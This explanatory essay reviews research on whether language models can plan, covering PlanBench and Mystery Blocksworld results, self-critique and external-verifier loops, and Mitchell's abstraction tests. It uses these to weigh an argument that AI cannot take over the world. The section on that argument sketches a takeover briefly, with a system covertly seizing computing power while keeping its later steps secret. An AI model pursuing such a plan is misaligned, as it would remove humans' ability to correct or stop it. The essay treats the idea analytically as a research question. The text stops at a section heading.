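# Claims that language models cannot plan, and what they imply about AI takeover

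## What is planning, and how would its absence rule out a takeover?

In artificial intelligence, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. Computer scientists have been writing programs that do this for more than half a century, and the field, called automated planning, has its own formal languages, test problems and international competition. When language models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 began to write plausible plans in ordinary English, some researchers in the field asked whether the plans worked. Between 2022 and 2024, several of them concluded that most did not, and that the models could not really plan at all. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made this case most persistently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies abstraction and analogy, raised related doubts about whether the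 models reason.

Some people went further and argued that because AI cannot plan, it cannot take over the world, so fears of a takeover are misplaced. Newer models have since done much better on planning tests. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, call the negative studies influential and report that the latest models' results overturn those studies' conclusion. Whether the old results ever supported the forecast that AI won't take over is a separate question that depends partly on what the tests counted as planning.

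### States, actions and plans

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment. An *action* turns one state into another. Every action has *preconditions*, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. Corrêa and colleagues use the example of a truck in Paris and a package bound for London. The precondition for driving to London is that the truck is in a city with a road to London, and the effect is that the truck is now in London and no longer where it was. The *goal* is a condition on the final state, here that the package is in London. It need not specify everything about that state, such as where the truck ends up. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, such as loading the package, driving to London and unloading it.

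Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides, gives the standard formal version. A planning domain consists of a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$ and a function $\gamma$, where $\gamma(s,a)$ is the state that results from doing action $a$ in state $s$. If $s$ does not meet the preconditions of $a$, then $\gamma(s,a)$ has no value. Starting from an initial state $s_0$, a plan $\langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$ produces

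$$s_1 = \gamma(s_0,a_1), \quad s_2 = \gamma(s_1,a_2), \quad \dots, \quad s_n = \gamma(s_{n-1},a_n).$$

The plan is *valid* if every one of these values exists and $s_n$ is a goal state.

So a plan can fail in only two ways. Either an action comes up when its preconditions do not hold, or the whole sequence runs and the goal is still not true at the end. A plan that sounds sensible still fails if one step in two hundred is illegal. These criteria are strict, but a computer can check them. *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1* (Howey and Long, 2003) describes VAL, a program that does this. VAL became possible once the third International Planning Competition had defined its problem language precisely enough for everyone to agree on what a valid plan was. A program that checks plans proposed by another system is an *external verifier*. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to check every plan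 their language models wrote and discarded those that failed.

A plan can be valid without being the shortest one. Planning researchers call the search for any valid plan *satisficing* planning, and the search for one that minimizes length or some other measure *optimal* planning. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests from Kambhampati's group, includes an example in which GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. A yellow block sat on the orange block, and the red block had nothing on it and sat on a blue one. Four actions are enough: take the yellow block off, put it down, pick up the orange block, and stack it on the red. GPT-4 used six because it also moved the red block to the table unnecessarily. The checker marked the answer as a success because the task was to produce a valid plan. On a separate test, the same group asked for an optimal plan,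 and there an answer with unnecessary actions like these would count as a failure.

Deleting the two wasted actions fixes GPT-4's plan, but deleting actions doesn't always produce a shortest plan. Nau distinguishes a *minimal* plan, which stops working if you delete anything from it, from a *shortest* one. A four-action plan can be minimal even if a different plan reaches the goal in one action.

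All of this belongs to *classical* planning, which makes strong assumptions. The world is finite and does not change during planning, there is only one actor, actions always have the predicted result, and the actor can see everything relevant. Nau notes that most real environments violate these assumptions, and that the violations are tolerable where the resulting errors are rare and do little harm.

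### A problem with three blocks

Blocksworld is the field's standard toy domain, in which a hand restacks blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. Cardiff University's *Blocks World*, a page of teaching notes, sets out four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table; the hand is empty |
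| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on X; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y has nothing on it |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y has nothing on it | X is on Y; the hand is empty |

In a problem with three blocks, C sits on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The obvious approach is to achieve one part of the goal, "A on B" or "B on C", and then the other.

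Suppose the solver first tries to put A on B. C is on top of A, so the solver unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B. Those four actions achieve half the goal. The other half needs B on C, but the solver cannot pick up B while A is on top of it, so it has to undo the first half. A solver that never undoes a finished subgoal gets stuck here. One that can backtrack unstacks A, puts it down, picks up B, stacks it on C, picks up A and stacks it on B, reaching the full goal after ten actions in total.

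Putting B on C first is no better. The solver picks up B and stacks it on C, which takes only two actions. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a pile of three, and the solver can't free it without taking B off C again.

Six actions solve the problem without undoing anything:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

No plan can be shorter than six actions, because each of the three blocks has to move at least once and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to release it.

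Bundy and Zimmer's *Tutorial 4*, solution notes for a University of Edinburgh course, compares this plan with the plans for the separate subgoals. To get only A on B, you would unstack C, put it down, pick up A and stack it on B. To get only B on C, you would pick up B and stack it on C. The six-action plan contains exactly these actions, with the second plan in the middle of the first. STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, could not find plans that interleave in this way. Researchers call the problem the Sussman anomaly after Gerald Sussman, who came across it during the doctoral work behind *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973). Because subgoals interact, a step that is correct for one part of a goal can be wrong for the whole, and the solver has to look ahead to notice.

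A valid Blocksworld plan is easy to find, however. *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1991) shows that a simple recipe always finds one when the goal specifies the whole arrangement: move every block that is out of place to the table, then build the towers from the bottom up. Each out-of-place block must move at least once, and the recipe moves it at most twice, so the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. In the three-block problem, the recipe produces the six-action plan. The anomaly disappears once the solver considers the whole tower instead of one pair of blocks at a time, and puts A on B only after checking that B is in its final place.

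Gupta and Nau prove that finding a *shortest* plan, by contrast, is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case without the running time becoming impractically long as blocks are added. The cause is what they call deadlock. Suppose A sits on C and D sits on E, and the goal is A on E and D on C. A cannot move onto E until D has left, and D cannot move onto C until A has left, so one of them has to wait on the table. A problem with many blocks can contain many deadlocks, and one well-chosen move may resolve several of them, so the hard part is finding the smallest set of moves that resolves them all. A solver that needs only some valid plan avoids this difficulty, so a system that cannot find one in Blocksworld is failing at a task that a two-line recipe solves.

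### Language models, reasoning models, agents and takeover

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict text. It writes an answer by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next, given the words so far. It writes a plan the same way it writes a recipe or a letter. The model has no built-in step for trying out alternative sequences of actions or checking their preconditions, so if it does anything like this, it learned to in training. Unless qualified, the term here refers to models that answer straight away, as GPT-3 and GPT-4 did.

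A *reasoning model* is a language model further trained, by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of intermediate text before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, is an example. In the intermediate text, the model can try a move, find that it buries a block it needs, and try another. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, sometimes wrote so much on a single planning problem that it reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words).

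An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. A classical plan, by contrast, is complete before the first action. Nau's simplest procedure for carrying out such a plan works through the list of actions and reports failure if the next one is impossible. In his slides, Nau then describes what can go wrong for a robot on an errand, such as a locked door, a gripper that slips or a person who has moved the object, and asks how the robot could notice and recover. An agent at least has a chance to do so, because it sees what happened before it chooses its next step.

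In a *takeover*, AI systems gain control of the world and humans can no longer correct or stop them. The argument from planning concerns only whether AI systems would be able to do this, not whether they would ever have goals that led them to attempt it.

### The argument and its three conclusions

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Takeover requires planning.
2. Language models cannot plan.
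3. The AI systems that matter will share this limit.

Therefore, takeover by those systems is very unlikely.

The blocks example shows why premise 1 is appealing. Gaining control of the world would presumably involve many interacting subgoals. For example, a system that openly seized a large amount of computing power might lose the secrecy that its later steps depended on. A system that cannot stack three blocks without one move spoiling the next seems unlikely to manage a takeover. It is a separate question whether a takeover would require the kind of planning that the tests measured, in which there is one actor and nothing changes unless it acts.

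The experiments concern premise 2. The view behind it, as Corrêa and colleagues summarize it, is that language models are sophisticated pattern matchers that write fluently but cannot work through a problem with many steps that depend on one another. "Cannot" may mean that certain models failed certain tests, or that something about predicting text prevents any such model from planning, however large it is and however long it is trained. Test scores bear directly on the first, weaker claim, but the second also needs an explanation of why the models fail.

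Premise 3 connects the models that researchers tested to the systems that people worry about, most of which do not exist yet. Without it, the argument applies only to models already on the market. Whether the premise holds depends on how much people can infer about the next generation of models from the current one.

Depending on how one reads premises 2 and 3, the argument supports quite different conclusions, and people often run them together:

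- **About the models of the day.** GPT-4 and its contemporaries will not take over, because they cannot plan. For this the weak reading of premise 2 is enough, and premise 3 has almost no work to do. The conclusion says nothing about the next release.
- **About language models as a kind.** No language model will ever be able to take over. This needs the strong reading of premise 2. It also needs a decision about what belongs to the kind, since reasoning models and most current agents are language models with additional training or additional machinery around them.
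- **About AI in general.** No AI system of any design will take over, or at least none will for a very long time. Premise 2 is only about language models, so premise 3 has to carry nearly all the weight. Nor can the claim be that no computer program plans, since classical planners do exactly that once a person has written out the problem for them. It has to be that no AI system will plan well enough in the open world, where nobody has written the problem out.

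"AI can't plan, so it can't take over" could express any of the three. Someone in 2023 could consistently have believed that GPT-4 was harmless because it couldn't plan and also worried a great deal about later models.

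## What did Kambhampati's planning tests find?

Most of the evidence for premise 2, the claim that language models cannot plan, came from Kambhampati's group. Kambhampati recalls in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that in the summer of 2022, claims that these models could reason still rested mostly on anecdotes. His group gave GPT-3 problems like those in the International Planning Competition, and it failed nearly all of them. The group turned the problems into a public benchmark, PlanBench, and tested new models on it for the next two years.

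### How PlanBench works

A generator makes up a random problem and writes it in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the notation that classical planners read. A translator then replaces each formal fact or action with a fixed English phrase. The prompt lists the available actions with their preconditions and effects, usually shows one solved example, and ends with a new starting state and goal. The model has to write its plan with one action per line so that the translator can convert it back to PDDL and a plan checker can run it. Valmeekam and colleagues count an answer as wrong if their program cannot extract a plan from it.

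Earlier researchers had often asked models for plans in everyday settings, such as moving things around a kitchen, without telling them which actions were available. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) object that nobody can mark such plans reliably, because there is no agreed set of rules and human judges tend to accept a plausible plan even if nobody could carry it out. In PlanBench, the prompt includes the rules and a program marks the plans.

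The full benchmark has about 26,250 prompts and eight kinds of test. In some, the model has to judge whether a given plan would work, predict what state it would lead to, or revise it after something unexpected happens. The results people usually cite come from one kind, in which the model has to produce any valid plan for each of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The shortest plans for these problems have between 2 and 16 actions. Gupta and Nau showed that finding any valid plan is the easy version of the task. The group also used 200 problems from the Logistics domain, in which trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between cities.

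The wording of the prompt affected the scores a lot. GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 Blocksworld problems when the prompt was in English and included an example, but only 75 when everything was in PDDL. The group has since reported the English scores, which are more favorable to the models.

### The same problems in other words

In plain Blocksworld, a model might produce a sensible sequence of moves from the words alone, without planning, because people have written a great deal about blocks and stacking. PlanBench therefore includes Mystery Blocksworld, which poses the same problems but replaces the usual words with misleading ones. The idea came from Drew McDermott, who introduced renamed domains at the 1998 planning competition to check that the competing programs would work in any domain.

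The table shows how the renaming changes a problem from the previous section, in which GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. A block is "clear" if it has nothing on it.

| | Plain | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Red is on blue; yellow is on orange; blue and orange are on the table; red and yellow are clear; the hand is empty | a craves b; d craves c; planet b; planet c; province a; province d; harmony |
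| Goal | Orange is on red | c craves a |
| Shortest plan | Unstack yellow from orange; put down yellow; pick up orange; stack orange on red | Feast d from c; succumb d; attack c; overcome c from a |

The prompt still gives every rule. For example, you can attack an object only if "province" and "planet" are true of it and "harmony" holds. Originally, this rule was that you can pick up a block only if it is clear and on the table and your hand is empty.

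GPT-4 found a valid six-action plan for the plain version. For the renamed version, Valmeekam and colleagues report that it answered: feast a from b, succumb a, attack d, overcome d from a, feast c from a. In terms of blocks, GPT-4 took the red block off the blue one, put it down, and then tried to pick up the yellow block as if it were on the table. The yellow block was still on the orange one, so the plan failed at the third step.

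A classical planner works only from the facts that each action requires and the facts that it changes. These are the same in both versions, so the meanings of the names do not affect it. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) ran the planner Fast Downward on both versions, and it solved all 600 problems in each, taking about a quarter of a second per problem. A system that depends on recalling similar text should do much worse after the renaming, because hardly any text about cravings and feasts resembles a block problem. The group therefore used the gap between a model's two scores as its main evidence about whether the model was searching or recalling.

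### From GPT-3 to LLaMA 3.1

After the first tests in 2022, the group published a study in February 2023 of two versions of GPT-3 and an open model called BLOOM, and reported an average success rate of about 3%. An expanded version of the study later that year added GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and by September 2024 the group had also tested models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. The table shows how many of 600 problems some of these models solved from English prompts. The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from the 2023 study and the rest from the 2024 one.

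| Model | Plain, with example | Plain, no example | Renamed, with example | Renamed, no example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | not tested | 0 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 | 26 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 170 | 213 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 356 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 329 | 19 | 0 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 284 | 376 | 21 | 5 |

GPT-4 solved about 34% of the plain problems in 2023. The best ordinary model in the September 2024 table, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%. On the renamed problems, no ordinary model reached 5% with either of these prompts. GPT-4 still had the highest score, with 26 problems solved, even though several newer models were far better at plain Blocksworld.

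The group tried several ways to help the models, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which the worked example shows the state before and after every action and explains why the action is allowed. With this help GPT-4 solved 54 of the renamed problems, or 9%, which is twice its earlier score but still very low. The prompting made almost no difference on the plain problems.

The group also tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of a particular task. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their solutions, after which it solved 122 of the 600 test problems, up from 6. Valmeekam and colleagues still describe the effect as limited. Kambhampati thinks even a large gain from fine-tuning would prove little, because the extra training just gives the model more to recall. A result in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) fits this view. A language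 model that researchers had trained to write plans produced no valid plans for renamed Blocksworld problems, and it tended to answer with the original Blocksworld actions instead of the renamed ones.

The group also gave GPT-4 a key listing which new word stood for which old one. Language models are good at translating, and GPT-4 could solve a third of the plain problems. If it could translate the renamed problems and then solve them, its score on them should have risen to near a third, but it rose only to 10%.

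### How people did

For a human baseline, Valmeekam and colleagues recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each person read the same rules as the models, saw a worked example and then got one plain Blocksworld problem, picked at random from the 600. The researchers recommended using pen and paper and paid a small bonus for a correct plan. Of the 50 participants, 39 (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were also as short as possible, although the researchers had not asked for that. The other 11 plans all contained an action that was impossible at that point in the plan. In a later experiment, 39 of a separate group of 49 people (80%) produced a valid plan without help from a model.

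With only 50 people tested, the human score has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. GPT-4's 34% was well below that range, and LLaMA 3.1's 62.6% was just under it. The conditions also differed, since the people could take their time and draw the blocks, while the models mostly answered straight away.

About a fifth of the participants failed, and nobody would conclude that they cannot plan. So a middling score on plain Blocksworld does not by itself show that a language model cannot plan. That claim depends much more on the results from the renamed problems and on Kambhampati's explanation of how language models produce their answers.

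### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati calls what language models do approximate retrieval. A language model rebuilds a likely continuation of its prompt, word by word, from patterns in its training text, whereas a database returns exactly what was stored in it. The model can therefore produce a plan that nobody has written before, but nothing guarantees that the plan works. A correct answer is also hard to interpret. Kambhampati gives the example of the job interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The first candidates had to work out the answer, but later ones had often read it in a book of interview questions, and an interviewer could no longer tell who had worked it out and who had remembered it.

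In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) also argue from computing time. Some problems take much longer to solve than others, but a language model spends the same time on each word whatever the question. If you ask it whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, it will answer yes or no just as quickly for a hard theorem as for an easy one, so it can't be working the answer out. This is persuasive for one-word answers but less so for plans, because a model that writes more also computes more. Kambhampati and colleagues answer this objection only in a footnote, where they say that step-by-step prompting changes the question, though they report elsewhere that such prompting did little to improve the models' plans. The computing-time argument also does little to explain the Blocksworld scores, since Gupta and Nau's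 recipe needs only a small amount of work before each move.

Kambhampati also divides planning into two parts. The first is knowledge of the domain, such as which actions exist, what they do and how people usually go about the task. The second is assembling this knowledge into an executable sequence in which no step spoils another. He grants that language models are very good at the first part. A wedding plan from a chatbot consists almost entirely of this kind of knowledge, and it looks complete because nobody runs it through a checker. In his view, many papers that credited models with planning tested only the first part or used tasks in which the steps hardly interact.

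Two of his group's experiments are relevant to this division. In one, the researchers gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a classical planner that starts from a draft and repairs it. LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's draft, 15.8 from nothing, and about 20 from a random plan of the same length. So GPT-4's plans contained something useful even when they were wrong. The benefit vanished on the renamed problems, where LPG needed 16.1 steps with GPT-4's draft and 15.8 without it.

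In the other experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues marked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans more leniently. They ignored all preconditions and every effect that makes a fact false, so no action could spoil another. More plans passed, as you would expect if GPT-4's weak point was assembling the steps, but about 39% still failed. Under these rules, a plan fails only if some part of the goal never comes about. The failed plans had therefore left out something the goal required, so the way the steps interacted was not the only problem.

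People who prompted the models by hand often had a better impression of their planning. Kambhampati suspects a version of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioner. A user who knows the right answer tells the model that a step looks wrong, and the model guesses again until the plan is right. The user has then done the planning, perhaps without noticing. He also doubts the method is useful when the user doesn't know the answer, which is when people most need help.

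### Can a model check its own plans?

If human feedback contaminates the test, the model could criticize its own plans instead. It is reasonable to expect this to work, because for many hard problems in computer science, such as sudoku, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Kambhampati replies that this difference matters only for a system that solves the problem. If a model retrieves a likely-sounding plan and then a likely-sounding verdict on it, he sees no reason why the verdict should be more reliable than the plan.

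Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested this on 100 random Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a second prompt asked GPT-4 whether the plan was valid and what was wrong with it. GPT-4 then used the criticism to write a new plan, and this repeated until it approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with a single attempt, 55 when it checked itself, and 88 when VAL did the checking. Self-checking helped somewhat, though the researchers point out that the gain may have come from having more attempts. Of the 45 final plans that were invalid, GPT-4 had approved 38. That number overstates how poorly it checked plans, because the loop stopped at the first approval, so most final plans were ones it had approved.

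In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati ran a broader version with 100 problems in each of four domains. The two new domains were the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and graph coloring, where the player colors the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The table gives GPT-4's percentage of correct answers. For the last column, GPT-4 received the same prompt up to 15 times without feedback, and an external checker accepted the first correct answer.

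| Domain | One attempt | Checks itself | External checker reports first error | External checker, same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

GPT-4 did worse in three domains when it checked its own answers, but better in plain Blocksworld, the domain Kambhampati's group studied most. His essay's unqualified claim that performance worsens with self-verification is therefore too strong.

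The damage came mainly from rejecting good answers. When Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 purely as a checker, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans. A loop with such a checker throws away its correct answers and carries on until it runs out of rounds. In plain Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 24 of 155 valid plans and accepted 64 of 345 invalid ones. (These counts imply that it was right 82% of the time. The paper gives 72%, so one of its figures must be wrong.)

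Checking a plan was no easier than building one, partly because both require keeping track of the state after every action. GPT-4 did this badly in both tasks, and its criticisms of plans often misstated which preconditions held.

The last column of the table suggests that much of the benefit of feedback comes from allowing many guesses and checking them reliably. In graph coloring, repeating the prompt worked slightly better than giving detailed feedback. In plain Blocksworld, however, feedback scored 19 points higher than repeating the prompt, so GPT-4 did make some use of being told what it got wrong.

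Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind later challenged the conclusion about self-checking in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They used ordinary models from October 2024. Their prompt told the model to check the plan one action at a time, testing each precondition and writing out the resulting state. The earlier experiments had let GPT-4 decide what form its criticism took. Without an external checker, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 49.8% to 89.3% on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld. On a hard set of Logistics problems, Gemini improved only from 18.9% to 32.8%.

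So at least some language models could check plain Blocksworld plans once told how, and the failures of 2023 were due partly to the prompt and partly to GPT-4. This also weakens Kambhampati and colleagues' corollary that models cannot improve by generating plans, criticizing them and training on the results, because it assumed that the criticism would be unreliable.

### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati proposed LLM-Modulo systems, in which a language model generates a plan and one or more external verifiers test it. If the plan fails, the system sends the errors back to the model, which generates another. If the verifiers are correct, every plan the system outputs is correct, and the model affects only whether the system finds one. Kambhampati and colleagues also use the model for other tasks, such as turning a user's request into formal language or helping experts write down the rules that the verifiers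 need.

The group tested the basic loop with GPT-4 and VAL on 50 problems per domain that GPT-4 had already failed, allowing up to 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 reached a valid plan on 82% of the Blocksworld problems, 70% of the Logistics problems, and only 10% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems. These scores understate GPT-4's overall success rate with feedback because they exclude the problems it solved on its first try. If GPT-4 solves 34% of Blocksworld problems on its first try and 82% of the rest with feedback, it solves about 88% in total, which matches what the self-checking study found with VAL on a fresh set of problems.

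One Logistics transcript gives an example of these rounds. Two packages and an airplane were in the same city, and the goal was to get both packages to another city. The worked example in the prompt involved a package in the other city, so its plan began by flying the airplane there to collect it. GPT-4's first answer copied that plan. It flew the empty airplane to the other city, tried to load packages that weren't there, and flew back. VAL reported the unmet precondition. GPT-4 then made four more invalid plans, all beginning with the same unnecessary flight, before it made a correct plan that loaded the packages first. The repeated mistake is consistent with approximate retrieval, but feedback from a very simple verifier was enough to get a correct plan in the end.

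LLM-Modulo narrows premise 2. The group claimed that a language model cannot plan *by itself*, and it found that a model plus a checker can often produce valid plans. But someone has to write down the rules of the domain for the checker, which is easy for stacking blocks and much harder for most of what people do.

### What the renaming does and does not show

The renaming results show that GPT-4's success on plain Blocksworld depended heavily on the problem's wording. A system that worked only from the stated preconditions and effects would have scored the same on both versions, so a good score on the plain version is weak evidence of a general ability to plan.

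One objection is that people depend on words too. Someone who reads "The yellow block is on the orange block" can picture the blocks and see which has to move first. "Object d craves object c" brings up no useful picture, so most readers would need to work through the renamed problem slowly on paper, and some would probably fail. The group gave its participants only plain problems, and there seems to be no published human score for Mystery Blocksworld, so nobody can say how many people would fail or how large a drop counts as abnormal.

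The new words may also mislead the model, as well as removing helpful cues. "Attack" and "pain" suggest things unrelated to the task, and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the renamed problems because it classed them as harmful. But misleading words cannot be the whole explanation. The group made another version with random strings of letters and digits, which suggest nothing, and GPT-4 solved only 12 of those 600 problems with an example and none without. The results with the translation key also weaken the objection. A person with the key could rewrite the problem in terms of blocks and solve it as usual, but GPT-4 gained little from having it.

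The renaming also does not isolate the ability to search for a plan. Checking a plan requires no search, yet GPT-4 rejected nearly all valid Mystery Blocksworld plans when asked only to check them. It apparently could not apply the renamed rules reliably even to a plan it was given. Its failure to find plans in that vocabulary is therefore weak evidence about whether it could search in a vocabulary it understood.

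Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, varied the wording more gradually by renaming a growing share of the words for facts in Blocksworld, such as "clear". This left every problem's structure and shortest plans unchanged. The share of valid plans from the language model they tested fell from 67.5% with none of these words renamed to 40% with all of them renamed. The model never refused, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible. Even 40% is far above the near-zero scores on Mystery Blocksworld in 2023 and 2024. The results are not directly comparable, though, because Mystery Blocksworld also renames the actions and uses deliberately misleading words.

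The tests strongly support the weaker reading of premise 2, that the ordinary models of 2022 to 2024 were unreliable planners when they worked alone. The stronger reading, that no language model can plan, holds only if the retrieval account is true of all of them. If that account is right, larger models with more training text should keep improving on plain Blocksworld but stay near zero on the renamed version. Every ordinary model the group had tested by September 2024 fitted this prediction, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released that month, did not.

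## What did Melanie Mitchell's reasoning tests find, and how have newer models done on them?

In Mitchell's tests, the solver sees a few examples, works out the general rule behind them (*abstraction*) and applies it to a new case (*analogy*). These tests do not involve planning, unlike Kambhampati's problems, where the prompt states the rules and the model has to find a sequence of actions that obeys them. A model could be good at one kind of problem and bad at the other.

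People cited the two sets of results together because both seemed to support Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) mentions that idea as one interpretation of language models' failures on unfamiliar problems. Mitchell has also publicly argued against fears of existential risk from AI.

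### Grid puzzles grouped by concept

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet left out language, and the puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, small numbers and simple geometry, so memorized text should help little.

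Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, argued that one correct answer is weak evidence that a solver has grasped the idea behind a puzzle, because the solver may have found a trick that works only on that puzzle. They wrote ten new puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "center" and "sameness", and gave each puzzle three test grids. In one sameness puzzle, the rule is to keep only the objects that have the same shape, and in another, only the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a gray line splits the grid in two, and the solver copies both parts if they are identical and only the left part if they are not. A solver that has grasped sameness should manage all three, while a trick that works on one will probably fail on the others.

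The researchers gave these puzzles to GPT-4, to 415 people and to the program that had won a 2020 ARC competition by searching through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations. Each solver had three guesses per test grid. Later that year, Mitchell and her coauthors retested GPT-4 with fuller instructions and a solved example. Some critics had called the comparison unfair because people saw pictures while GPT-4 received rows of numbers, so the group also tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 48 especially simple puzzles.

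| Solver | 480 test grids | 48 simplest puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 95% |
| 2020 competition winner | 52% | 81% |
| GPT-4, short prompt | 19–25% | not tested |
| GPT-4, instructions and solved example | 33% | 65–69% |
| GPT-4V | not tested | 23–25% |

People scored at least 83% on every concept. With the better prompt, GPT-4 ranged from 13% on "extract objects" to about 60% on one of the "top and bottom" groups. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not robustly form abstractions about basic concepts in unfamiliar contexts. The evidence for this is good. The better prompt raised GPT-4's score, and the researchers excluded 67 people from the human figure for careless answers, but neither comes close to explaining the 58-point gap between people and GPT-4.

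The program that won the competition scored 52%, well above GPT-4, by searching through operations that a person had written for this one kind of puzzle. That is a reason not to treat these scores as a direct measure of understanding.

### Analogies in an altered alphabet

Mitchell's other line of evidence uses analogies between strings of letters, which she and Douglas Hofstadter introduced for testing computer models of analogy. For example, if *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, then *i j k l* should change to *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Harder problems add more differences between the two strings. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and GPT-3 did about as well as the students.

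The ordinary alphabet appears in order often in any large collection of text, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. Two groups tested this possibility by changing the alphabet. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, used an invented alphabet and included some problems that moved two letters at a time instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with rearranged alphabets and with alphabets made of symbols.

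Suppose, for example, that the alphabet begins *k q a m t e p s*, and *k q a m* changes to *k q a t*. What does *a m t e* change to? In this alphabet, *t* follows *m*, so the rule is again to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after *e* is *p*, so the answer is *a m t p*. A solver that reverts to the ordinary alphabet would answer *a m t f*.

On the simplest problems, Lewis and Mitchell collected 1,876 answers from people and 2,140 from the GPT models. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), Mitchell's group later summed up both critiques as showing that the GPT models were not robust to changes that did not affect people's performance. Altering the alphabet is much like the renaming in Mystery Blocksworld, but Lewis and Mitchell also tested people for comparison.

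Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the critics had misunderstood some of the original test materials and that language models can solve the altered problems too. Part of their evidence came from letting a model write and run code, which makes it easy to number the letters of an unfamiliar alphabet and look up the next one. If a model needs only that help, it had understood the analogy, and its earlier failures came from losing track of positions in the alphabet. A skeptic can answer that finding the next letter is part of the problem, and that people do it without a computer.

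Lewis and Mitchell's paper, which came out later the same year, includes comprehension checks that bear on this dispute. In one, the model gets an altered alphabet and a letter from it, and has to give the next letter. If a model passes this check but still fails the analogy, the failure can't be explained simply by the model not knowing which letter comes next. But the check covers only one step, and a harder problem may need several in a row. So the results with altered alphabets show that the GPT models' skill was fragile, but not which part of the task caused the failures.

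### Whether the models understand

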